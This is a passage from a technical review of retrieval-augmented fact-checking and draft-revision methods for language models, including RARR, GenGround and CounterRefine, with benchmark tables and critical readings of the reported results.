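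The gap varied with the task. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most elaborate method of adding citations afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart found 37%. On a set of scientific papers, the two orders performed almost equally. The ALCE result may not be due to timing alone, because the higher-scoring method also searches repeatedly and verifies each citation.

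The FEVER figures are hard to interpret. For citations written with the text, Saxena and colleagues report 94% correctness, defined as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 27% coverage, defined as the share of reference citations present. Recall is nearly the same as coverage, and with a recall of 27% the harmonic mean can't exceed 43%, so the two measures must count different things.

Retrieval made a larger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citations written with the text from 27% to 77%.

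### Hiding the draft from the checker

RARR sends the question to the search engine without the draft, but the model sees both the draft and the snippet when it checks for agreement. A model that can see a claim may simply repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) measured this effect without search in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their model drafts a response, writes questions that test its facts, answers them from memory and then revises the draft.

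For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York City. Asked separately where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, and the revised list dropped both. The main experiments used Llama 65B and varied what the model could see when it answered the questions:

| Version | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia category lists, precision | Biographies, FActScore |
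|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint: draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step: draft hidden | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Factored: draft hidden, one prompt per question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, then each answer compared with the draft | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

FActScore is the percentage of facts in a text that an automatic checker with retrieval finds supported. Hiding the draft helped on every task. Open questions also helped, with a precision of 0.22 on the category lists, compared with 0.19 for yes/no questions that contained the claim. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. RARR's questions are also mostly open. For example, "How often does your nostrils switch?" doesn't mention 45 minutes.

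Part of the gain comes from deleting content. The average number of wrong names in a Wikidata list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3.

Without new evidence or a hidden draft, a second look usually does harm. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again with the review in view. These are the accuracies before and after one round:

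| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 38.1 | 26.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 | 82.0 → 79.5 | 49.0 → 49.0 |

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 on CommonSenseQA this way, since correct drafts were never revised. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models could not tell whether their own answers were right, and that asking them to review an answer made them more likely to switch to a different option.

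The two studies are compatible. Chain-of-Verification uses new, narrower questions and can improve a list by deleting a doubtful name, whereas a multiple-choice answer can only change to another option. Both studies used models from 2023, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

Newer work still treats letting the checker see the draft as a problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies AI judges that can run their own checks, and suggests that an earlier verdict can affect both what a judge looks for and how it interprets the results, though less so when a test suite can settle the matter. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that sees only one claim and the passage cited for it, and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve the source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) goes further for questions about medical images by having one model call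 record the visual evidence without seeing any answer, and another match that record to two unlabelled answers, one of which is the draft.

A checker with all the evidence can still judge it badly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one search pass found the complete reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims, yet 56 of the 62 errors occurred despite the system having that evidence. Most often, the system gave no verdict where the reference labels give one. When the system searched larger collections, 37 errors involved evidence missing from the collection, 28 involved evidence that the search missed, and 20 occurred with complete evidence. Gao and colleagues suspect that better search would also bring much of the remaining gain for RARR, which searches the open web.

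### Reports that begin as drafts

Systems that write long research reports mostly search before they write. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes the products from OpenAI and Google as planning, searching and then writing once. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), 86 runs both searched and saved a draft, and 84 of them saved their first draft after their last search.

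Google's Test-Time Diffusion Deep Researcher reverses this order. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, compare the system to image generators that start from noise and clean it up. It writes a plan and a rough report, mostly from memory. It then looks for gaps in the draft, searches for information to fill one, revises the draft with the result, and repeats this up to 20 times. A final model call writes the report from all the search results and revisions. Because each new search can target what the draft lacks, the system can find omissions that RARR would miss.

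Han and colleagues tested three versions built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Self-evolution" means that the system writes several variants of each plan, question or answer, criticises and revises them, and merges the results. On the two report-writing sets, the score is the percentage of comparisons won against OpenAI Deep Research. On the others, it is the percentage of correct answers:

| Version | LongForm Research | DeepConsult | Humanity's Last Exam, search questions | GAIA |
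|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then write | 39.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 61.8 |
| With self-evolution | 60.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 63.0 |
| With self-evolution and a draft | 69.1 | 74.5 | 33.9 | 69.1 |

The last two rows show the effect of the draft alone, which added 8.2 and 14.7 points on the reports. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about seven questions out of 200. Revising a draft takes extra model calls, but the benefit doesn't seem to come only from more searching, since nine rounds with a draft beat 20 rounds without one by 4.2 points in win rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the reports, after the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings. None of these scores measures how many false statements from the first draft remain in the final report.

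Other evidence for drafting early is weaker. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) tested a system that expands its outline after reading its own draft. With the same Qwen3 model, it scored 50.72 on DeepResearch Bench, against 49.90 for writing from a fixed outline. The system retrieves sources before writing each section, so the draft contains little from memory. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) describes a system that writes the report in one pass after searching, skipping the repeated revision of Google's Test-Time Diffusion system to save time. It scored 46.21 on the same benchmark, close to OpenAI Deep Research at 46.45, but Prateek did not compare it with Google's system.

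Repeated revision can also damage text that was already correct. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their own reports. When the agents were asked only to reflect and revise, between 8.5% and 20.5% of the points a report had covered got worse, and only one agent clearly improved its coverage. For Perplexity's agent, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by more than 55 percentage points.

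When given feedback about a specific gap, the agents filled it at least 90% of the time but damaged 23.5% to 38.6% of the points already covered. Better prompts and a separate agent for revision did not solve the problem. RARR avoids much of this damage by editing one span at a time and rejecting large changes, though Gao and colleagues did not design its prompts for long documents.

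## GenGround: drafting and checking each step of a multi-step question

RARR checks a passage after the model has finished writing it, so on a multi-step question an early error can spoil the later steps before any check begins. GenGround, which Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generate-then-Ground in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering*, therefore checks the draft of each step before the model writes the next.

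### Why one search misses documents

A multi-hop question needs facts from several documents, and often a system can't search for one fact until it has found another. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about the Greyhound bus station in the city where the artist behind *Darlings* formed a band. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, who formed Broken Social Scene in Toronto, where Greyhound buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. Kevin Drew and Toronto are bridge entities, meaning that they link the steps but don't appear in the question.

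A search with the full question returns passages that share its words, such as ones about greyhound dogs and a person named Darling. On MuSiQue, a test set whose questions each chain together two to four simple ones, standard RAG found all the needed passages for 46% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop questions and 1% of four-hop questions. Four existing systems that search repeatedly with sub-questions found them for 19% to 41% of the three-hop questions.

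### The loop

GenGround repeats four steps, with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as the model:

1. **Draft.** The model reads the original question Q and a record H of the earlier sub-questions and their corrected answers. It writes the next sub-question, qᵢ, and answers it from memory with aᵢ.
2. **Search.** The dense retriever ColBERTv2 searches Wikipedia with qᵢ alone and returns ten passages.
3. **Check.** The model sees Q, qᵢ, the draft aᵢ and the passages. It quotes the most relevant evidence and writes a corrected answer, ãᵢ.
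4. **Carry forward.** GenGround adds the sub-question and corrected answer to the record, so Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ∪ {(qᵢ, ãᵢ)}.

One HotpotQA question is about the month in which a documentary festival takes place, and identifies the festival only by the fortnightly British literary journal that presents it. The model's first sub-question was about the festival's name, and its draft answer was "The Fortnightly Review Documentary Film Festival". A passage gave the name as the London International Documentary Festival, so the model changed its answer. The next sub-question was when that festival takes place, and a passage confirmed the model's draft answer of March and April.

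During the check, the model reads the passages three at a time. If it finds relevant evidence in the first three, it stops. Otherwise it outputs "Empty" and moves on to the next three, and finally to the tenth passage alone. This keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt, but a plausible wrong passage in the first batch can end the check before the model reaches a better one.

If GenGround finds no evidence in any batch of documents, it keeps the draft. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the documents lack the needed correction or contain misinformation. *DualRAG* (2025), which uses GenGround as a baseline, notes that GenGround has no clear stopping rule and always runs to the step limit.

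### When a wrong draft survives

Suppose that the search for the festival's name had missed the passage about the London festival. This is how the error would spread:

1. The ten passages cover literary journals and essay collections, and none names a festival. All four batches come back empty, so "The Fortnightly Review Documentary Film Festival" goes into the record as the answer.
2. The model now asks, "In what month is the Fortnightly Review Documentary Film Festival held?" and drafts "June" from memory.
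3. No passage describes that festival, but the retriever still returns the ten closest matches, which are about other documentary festivals. One is DOC NYC, held every November in New York.
4. If the model accepts the DOC NYC passage as evidence, it answers November. If it rejects every passage, it keeps June.

The second search might still return the page on the London festival, which shares the words "documentary" and "festival". But the name in the sub-question isn't on the page, so a careful model would reject it, though a less careful one might get the right month by chance. The loop doesn't return the model to the first step.

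A similar mix-up occurred with one of the baselines, Generator-Retriever-Generator, which reads generated and retrieved text together. It generated a question about when "the annual documentary film festival" takes place, without naming the festival. Its context included both DOC NYC and the London festival, and it answered November.

Each step's accuracy matters because errors compound across steps. If each step has probability s of ending up correct when the earlier ones did, a question with k steps is answered correctly about sᵏ of the time. If, for example, memory alone got 70% of steps right and a check raised this to 82%, accuracy would rise from 49% to 67% on two-step questions and from 24% to 45% on four-step ones.

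Errors in finding the bridge entity are common in newer systems too. Kang and Li criticise those that write all their sub-questions in advance, because such systems have to guess the bridge entities. One of them needed the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme but asked for the composer's label, so it ended with the owner of the wrong company. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system got an intermediate step wrong, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer.

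In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the missing passages a better-directed search could find. In their example, a system asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper, may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage instead of Frederick Douglass's. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, a strong search agent gave 577 wrong answers, 383 of which lacked a required passage. Adding a written list of unanswered sub-questions, with the same retriever, reduced that number to 274.

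Total errors barely changed, from 577 to 572. The model more often gave up, or marked a sub-question as answered before it had enough evidence. GenGround also risks settling on an answer too early whenever it accepts the first batch of documents that seems relevant.

### Results on four test sets

Shi and colleagues sampled about 1,400 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, another set built from Wikipedia. They also used StrategyQA's yes/no questions. Accuracy here is the percentage of outputs that contain the accepted answer. All the systems ran on gpt-3.5-turbo:

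| System | How it answers | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reasons from memory | 30.79 | 13.21 | 32.46 | 67.83 |
| GenRead with sub-questions | Writes passages, no search | 43.32 | 17.58 | 41.63 | 68.13 |
| Generator-Retriever-Generator with sub-questions | Reads generated and retrieved text | 45.18 | 17.91 | 40.48 | 75.21 |
| DSPy | Searches, then answers | 42.43 | 13.40 | 43.43 | 71.78 |
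| SearChain | Answers, then checks | 46.76 | 17.07 | 42.14 | 76.95 |
| GenGround | Answers, then checks, step by step | 47.27 | 20.24 | 45.61 | 77.12 |

GenGround scored highest on all four datasets, but some of the margins are tiny. It beat SearChain by 0.51 points on HotpotQA, which is about seven questions, and by 0.17 on StrategyQA. The paper describes a gain of 4 to 6 points over DSPy and SearChain, but its own table doesn't support that for SearChain. SearChain also generates answers and then corrects them, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether drafting beats searching first. GenGround's margin over DSPy, which searches first, is larger, at 2.2 to 6.8 points.

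With 1,400 questions, a score near 47% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) similarly warns of an interval of about 0.04 for average F1 (a word-overlap score from 0 to 1) on 1,000 sampled questions. Because all the systems answered the same questions, a paired test could detect smaller differences, but Shi and colleagues only tested whether two runs of GenGround differed.

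The accuracy measure may also favour SearChain, whose longer answers are more likely to contain the accepted one. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, GenGround scored 55.73 on HotpotQA and SearChain scored 48.12. Human annotators also scored answers to 120 questions from the four sets. GenGround got 52.75, DSPy 51.24, Generator-Retriever-Generator 49.71 and SearChain 46.30. A 1.5-point lead over DSPy on 120 questions is weak evidence that GenGround is better.

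GenGround's accuracy on HotpotQA still depended on search quality, rising from 42.21 with BM25 to 48.95 with Google. It also depended on the model, falling to 38.31 with the much smaller Mistral 7B. Training Mistral on about 46,000 corrections written by ChatGPT raised its accuracy to 42.08. The training set left out every example with an empty citation, so the training didn't cover keeping a draft answer when no evidence was found.

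### What each part contributes

The paper's ablations remove one part of GenGround at a time. Their names can mislead, because "without deduction" removes the sub-questions and keeps the draft:

| Version | What changes | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GenGround | Nothing | 47.27 | 77.12 |
| Without deduction | The model drafts one answer to the whole question, then checks it | 41.08 | 66.51 |
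| Without grounding | The model answers directly from retrieved passages | 41.35 | 72.34 |
| Without batching | The model reads all the passages at once | 45.03 | 71.72 |

Drafting and checking a single answer to the whole question scored lower on StrategyQA than reasoning from memory without search (67.83). The paper's closest test of drafting against retrieving first is the version without grounding, which GenGround beat by 5.9 and 4.8 points. However, that version also drops the instruction to find and quote evidence, which could account for some or all of the gain. The paper doesn't test a version that removes only the draft and keeps the quoting.

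Kang and Li's results support the idea behind batching. On 92 MuSiQue questions that one search can answer, giving gpt-4o-mini ten passages instead of five raised the share of prompts with all the needed passages from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Deleting the irrelevant passages from the ten raised accuracy to 79.3%.

### Repairs and failures

Three annotators examined 100 HotpotQA cases to see where GenGround's answers came from. The model answered correctly from memory in 28.7% of them. In another 24.5%, the check corrected a wrong draft, and in 5.6% a correct draft became wrong. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 41.2% were wrong both before and after the check.

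Shi and colleagues take the 5.6% as a sign that the model usually makes good use of the documents. But only 34.3% of the drafts were correct to begin with (28.7 + 5.6), so the check made about one in six correct drafts wrong. In Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' run with DPR, on single-step questions, the comparable loss was about 6.4%. GenGround's check also corrected only 37% of the wrong drafts. Even so, it corrected more than four drafts for every one it made wrong, and accuracy rose by about 19 points.

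These results come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how much current models would gain. Newer models still need documents for this kind of question. Without retrieval, Qwen3.6-35B correctly answered only 19.8% of MuSiQue and 42.7% of HotpotQA questions in Kang and Li's tests.

### Choosing between memory and search

GenGround searches at every step, even when the model already knows the answer. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to choose instead.

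*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) chooses between answering from memory and searching for each sub-question. To create training data, the system tries both options and keeps the path that reaches the right final answer with the fewest searches. The model first learns to imitate these paths and then trains on pairs that show the better choice at each step. With Llama 3 8B, DeepRAG scored 48.1 exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA with 1.09 searches per question, compared with 35.8 for reasoning over passages from a search with the original question. Using only memory did poorly, searching for every sub-question did better, and choosing did best. On a set of time-sensitive questions, however, always searching scored higher than choosing, 55.5 to 53.0.

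A model can also decide just once, before it starts answering, whether to search. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels a question as answerable from memory if the model gets it right in at least half of its attempts, then trains the model to predict that label. With Qwen2.5 3B, this averaged 36.0 exact match over seven datasets, slightly below the 38.1 of Search-R1, a trained agent that searches for virtually every question. AdaSearch cut searches by 34% to 38%. It lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA and 1.7 on MuSiQue but gained 1.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A single decision per question is poorly suited to multi-step questions where the model knows one fact but not the other.

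Relying on memory when a search is needed seems to be the more costly mistake. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, used a second model to check every step that a trained agent answered from memory. In most of their runs, 29% to 58% of those steps contained an error. At most 8.4% of searches were needless, meaning that the agent could have given the same answer without one. They then rewarded Qwen2.5 3B for avoiding one or both mistakes:

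| Mistakes the reward discourages | Answer accuracy | Memory steps with errors | Needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3 | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| Needless searches | 58.8 | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Missed searches | 63.3 | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| Both | 64.1 | 38.1% | 4.9% |

Discouraging only needless searches made the agent rely on memory when it shouldn't have, and accuracy fell slightly. Most of the gain came from discouraging the agent from skipping searches it needed. These agents have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models would know more of the facts.

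Kang and Li's DeFT-RAG has the strongest recent results on multi-step questions. Like GenGround, it writes one sub-question at a time, but it retrieves passages before answering instead of drafting an answer from memory. A small trained model discards irrelevant passages and decides when the collected answers are enough. With gpt-4o-mini, DeFT-RAG answered 62.9% of MuSiQue questions correctly, against 41.2% for standard RAG and 57.7% for the best of 13 baselines. The baselines did not include GenGround, so it is still untested whether adding a draft to each step would improve such a system.

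DeFT-RAG can also reuse answers it found earlier in retrieved passages. When a new sub-question means the same as an old one, it skips the search and copies the stored answer. Across 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it reused answers for 23.1% of sub-questions, which cut model calls by 12.9% with no loss of accuracy.

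## CounterRefine: searching again with the draft answer in the query

RARR and GenGround both keep the draft answer out of the search query, while *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) deliberately includes it. Searching with the question alone finds pages about the topic, but adding the draft answer, such as a name or date, may make it easier to find a page that confirms or refutes that answer.

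An earlier system called ReFeed shows how a wrong draft can help. In *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked a model when *Deadpool 2* came out, and it answered June 1, 2018 from memory. Searching with the question alone found a passage announcing that same date, but adding the draft to the query found a later passage that gives May 18 as the release date and June 1 as the date originally planned.

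### From the first search to KEEP or REVISE

CounterRefine adds a second round of searching and a second model call to standard RAG. One of its test questions asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018.

1. **Search.** The question goes to OpenAI's web search, which returns up to five snippets.
2. **Draft.** The model writes a short answer from the snippets, without hedging. For the Jerlov Award it wrote "Collin Roesler", which is wrong. The model answers from memory only if this step fails to produce a valid answer.
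3. **Search again.** CounterRefine repeats the original question and also searches with the question plus the draft. If the question asks for a person, place, date or number, it searches with the draft alone as well. The Jerlov question therefore produces three queries, two of which contain "Collin Roesler". Each returns up to five snippets, and CounterRefine merges them with the first five and removes duplicates.
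4. **Decide.** The model reads the question, the draft and the merged snippets. It outputs KEEP or REVISE, a short answer and one supporting snippet. The prompt tells it to revise only if the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer. In this case, an entry in a list of award winners named Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the model chose REVISE.
5. **Validate.** Fixed rules accept or reject the revision without calling a model. They accepted "Annick Bricaud", the right answer.

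Huang and Deng credit the search that included the draft answer with finding the list of winners. If Roesler won the award in another year, the list would contain both Roesler's name, which was in the query, and the right answer.

### Rules that guard a revision

The validator returns the draft instead of the revision if the revised answer

- is empty, is not an answer, or matches the draft;
- is anything but "yes" or "no" when the question calls for one of them;
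- reads like a clause, runs too long or opens with a description when the question asks for a name;
- contains no date or number when the question asks for one;
- comes without a supporting snippet;
- shares too few words with its snippet.

CounterRefine then tidies the accepted answer, for example by reducing it to a four-digit year or removing a description in brackets after a name.

The first four rules check only the form of the answer. The last two check that the model has quoted a snippet and that the answer appears in it, at least roughly. No rule checks whether the snippet answers the question or occurs in the retrieved text. The rules also apply only to revisions, so a wrong draft with no support is kept if the model chooses KEEP.

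### Results on SimpleQA

Huang and Deng ran the system on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The baseline is the first search and draft with the same model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Baseline RAG | CounterRefine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

In the Claude run, CounterRefine revised 5.6% of the answers, or about 242. Of these revisions, 180 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 8 did the opposite. The other 54 or so didn't affect correctness, for instance because they replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain is (180 − 8) / 4,326 = 3.98%, which matches the four points in the table. Claude declined to answer 1.2% of questions both before and after revision, so the gain doesn't come from a change in how many it answered.

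CounterRefine made about 0.3% of Claude's correct drafts wrong, a far smaller share than the check that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues ran with DPR. But their drafts came from the model's memory, which retrieved passages can easily contradict, while CounterRefine's drafts are already based on five of the snippets that the model sees again when it decides. CounterRefine's caution also limits its benefit, since it repaired only about 11% of the wrong drafts.

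The GPT-5 figures are less reliable. SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The second share can't be lower than the first, so F1 can't be lower than the first either. The first version of the paper lists F1 scores for GPT-5 of 58.6 before and 72.1 after, both below the corresponding shares of all questions answered correctly, 67.3 and 73.1. At least one set of figures must be wrong or follow a different definition. Claude's scores are consistent.

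Tests on 100 SimpleQA questions had suggested much larger gains, 10 points for Claude and 14 for GPT-5, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's small HotpotQA samples.

### Right names, wrong facts

In most of the harmful revisions that Huang and Deng examined, the model confused the requested fact with a related one. One question was who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the new evidence described the government behind the appointment, and the model switched to Indira Gandhi. Another question was when the Colombian municipality of Arboletes was founded. The model replaced 1920 with August 1958, the date of a different event in the town's history.

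The validator can't catch these errors. "Indira Gandhi" is a short name, "August 1958" is a date, and each presumably appeared in the snippet the model quoted.

Retrievers may contribute to the problem by matching names better than relations. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers, including DPR, Contriever and E5, on pairs of short template sentences. In each pair, one sentence expressed the relation in the query but with an unexpected answer, and the other contained the answer that the retriever's underlying language model predicted, but in the wrong relation. In all eight retrievers, the more strongly the model predicted an answer, the more the scores shifted towards the sentence with the wrong relation, though the correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.30.

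CounterRefine's queries name an answer, unlike the queries in that test, which probably strengthens the effect. But OpenAI's web search may rank pages differently from the retrievers in that test, and real pages are much longer than one sentence.

### What the second pass costs and adds

The SimpleQA baseline uses one search and one model call. CounterRefine uses three or four searches and two calls, and the model may read up to 20 snippets instead of five before deciding. A fairer baseline would match those numbers, perhaps by searching with reworded versions of the question and then having the model reconsider its answer. Without that comparison, the four-point gain measures the value of the whole second pass, and the share due to putting the draft answer in the query is unknown.

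CounterRefine drafts its answer from retrieved text, so it is retrieve-then-read with a check at the end. The baseline is the same system without the check, so the results also don't show that drafting before retrieval works.

Huang and Deng did compare variants of the second pass, but only on 300 HotpotQA questions. These are exact-match scores:

| Variant | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
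| Full CounterRefine | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| Second search with the original question only | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| No validator | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| No tidying of accepted answers | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Simple reconsideration of the draft | 74.7 | 72.0 |

Leaving the draft out of the query did not change either model's score. Simple reconsideration lowered Claude's score by 1.3 points, or four questions, and raised GPT-5's by one question. The paper's first version reports a score of 74.0 for Claude with full CounterRefine on 300 HotpotQA questions, so the change between versions is larger than any gap in the table.

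This test was unlikely to show a benefit from better queries. In Huang and Deng's HotpotQA setting, each question comes with its own small set of paragraphs, and the first pass can keep up to ten of them, so even a well-worded second search has almost nothing new to find. The draft could matter more on SimpleQA, where the search covers the web, but the paper has no such ablation there. Huang and Deng accept that their results don't show how much of the SimpleQA gain came from each of the new queries, the validator and the tidying.

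### Earlier tests of the draft as a query

ReFeed comes closer to a test of drafting from memory. The model first answers without documents. BM25 then searches Wikipedia with the question and the draft, and the model revises its answer after reading ten passages. These are the exact-match scores for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
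|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 29.9 | 65.8 | 26.0 |
| Retrieve-then-read | 31.7 | 61.4 | 35.2 |
| ReFeed | 39.6 | 68.9 | 41.5 |

With Codex and worked examples, the lead over retrieve-then-read shrank to between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The full system also drafts several answers, searches with each, and keeps either the draft or the revision, whichever the model assigns the higher probability. On Natural Questions, Codex scored 43.9 with retrieve-then-read, 45.1 with a single draft, and 46.4 with several. No variant searches with the question alone while still showing the model its draft, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the query either.

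ReFeed also gives an early example of this kind of search turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked when the third season of *Grace and Frankie* came out, the model correctly answered March 24, 2017. The search with that date in the query returned a passage listing the release dates of several seasons, and the model changed its answer to January 19, 2018, when the fourth season came out.

Iter-RetGen, from *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023), offers a cleaner comparison. The model first answers from five retrieved paragraphs, writing out its reasoning. The system adds that whole response to the question, searches again, and has the model answer again from five paragraphs. The second prompt doesn't contain the first response, so only the search query has changed.

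On 500 HotpotQA questions, exact match rose from 39.2 after the first pass to 44.1 after the second and 45.8 after the fourth. The second pass added less on 2WikiMultihopQA (33.7 to 34.9) and on two-hop MuSiQue questions (24.2 to 26.4). These gains make sense for multi-step questions, where the first response may supply a bridge entity for the next search. One question asks for the height of the player who won an Australian football award in 2015. The first response named the right player, Jesse Hogan, but gave the wrong height. With his name in the query, the second search found his own page, which listed the correct height.

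### Newer tests with a guess in the query

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER*, tested a related method on multiple-choice medical questions. The model picks a provisional answer, then writes three queries: one to find support for that answer, one to find facts that separate it from the alternatives, and one to look up important details in the question. In a final call, the model answers from at most 15 passages, without the provisional answer in its prompt. HYPER needs two more model calls and two more searches than standard RAG.

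Averaged over four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, HYPER scored 75.0% on the MedQA exam questions, against 69.1% for standard RAG and 70.7% for a method that rewords the question into several queries. Removing the supporting query lowered HYPER's score to 72.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others. Chang and colleagues then split the results from both of their medical test sets by whether the guess was right:

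| Method | Guess right (6,888 cases) | Guess wrong (2,560 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 88.9 | 35.7 |
| Standard RAG | 85.5 | 39.3 |
| Reworded queries | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| HYPER | 91.9 | 39.8 |

Compared with reworded queries, HYPER gained about 390 correct answers where the guess was right and lost about 50 where it was wrong, so its advantage came from preserving correct guesses. When the guess was wrong, the final answer repeated it 41.3% of the time, even though the guess was not in the final call's input. The supporting query does not appear to be the cause, because removing its passages in these cases lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 37.9%.

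Despite its name, CounterRefine does not search specifically for evidence against the draft, but FVA-RAG (Ravishankara, 2025) does. It drafts an answer from retrieved text, writes "kill queries" meant to find refutations, and revises the draft if a separate model detects a contradiction. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite answers based on common misconceptions, FVA-RAG scored about 80% with GPT-4o. Prompted versions of Self-RAG and CRAG, two other systems that grade their own evidence, scored 71% to 74%.

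With counter-evidence added to the collection, FVA-RAG was right on 107 questions that CRAG got wrong, but wrong on 57 that CRAG got right, so searching for refutations still did some harm. Ravishankara did not test plain RAG, and a question set built around misconceptions favours a system that looks for objections.

A draft's slant can change which documents a search finds while leaving the final verdicts largely stable. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write HyDE-style passages that supported a claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and searched with each. For 500 claims, the documents found with the supporting and refuting passages had an overlap of 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

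FineVerify (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a single draft by having a search agent answer the same question up to four times. It splits the question into separate conditions, looks for evidence on each condition for each candidate answer, and picks the candidate with the most support. Average accuracy on four sets of search questions rose from 59.2% for a single attempt to 67.4% with GPT-5 mini, and from 71.3% to 76.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. Most of that gain came from having several attempts to choose from, because taking the answer in which the model reported the most confidence already reached 65.8% and 75.5%, respectively.

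FineVerify also gives a candidate no credit for a condition if the search finds nothing about it. When Zhao and colleagues counted such conditions as supported, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard browsing questions, fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% it got with a single attempt. CounterRefine, like GenGround, has only one candidate and keeps it when the search finds nothing.

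## Return or Revise: checked drafts and standard retrieval on the same questions

The CounterRefine results don't show whether drafting from memory beats searching first. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested this most directly. For each of 25,870 questions, they produced a closed-book draft, a revision of that draft, and a standard-RAG answer from a model that never saw the draft, and they graded all three by the same standard.

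### Three answers to every question

The questions are the test sets of Natural Questions and TriviaQA plus all of PopQA, which makes up 55% of the total.

1. Llama 3.1 8B answers from the question alone. This is the draft.
2. A retriever searches Wikipedia with the question and returns five passages of 100 words.
3. The same Llama model reads the question, the draft and the passages, and keeps or replaces the draft.
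4. In a separate call, it answers from the question and the same five passages, without the draft.
5. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, grades all three answers.

The researchers ran the experiment with three retrieval setups: DPR, BM25, and BM25 followed by the reranker MonoT5. They repeated it with the open model OLMo 3 7B in place of Llama as both drafter and refiner.

The revision and the standard-RAG answer use the same passages, so retrieval quality can't explain a difference between them. But the prompts differ in their instructions as well as in whether they include a draft. The refiner must keep the draft if the evidence is irrelevant, ambiguous or conflicting, while the standard-RAG prompt tells the model to give its best guess when the passages don't help. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of showing the model a draft.

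### Llama does better with revision, OLMo with standard RAG

These are the percentages of correct answers when a system uses the same method for every question:

| Model and retrieval | Draft | Revision | Standard RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPR | 47.38 | 53.65 | 49.12 |
| Llama, BM25 | 47.38 | 54.63 | 50.51 |
| Llama, BM25 reranked | 47.38 | 57.75 | 55.85 |
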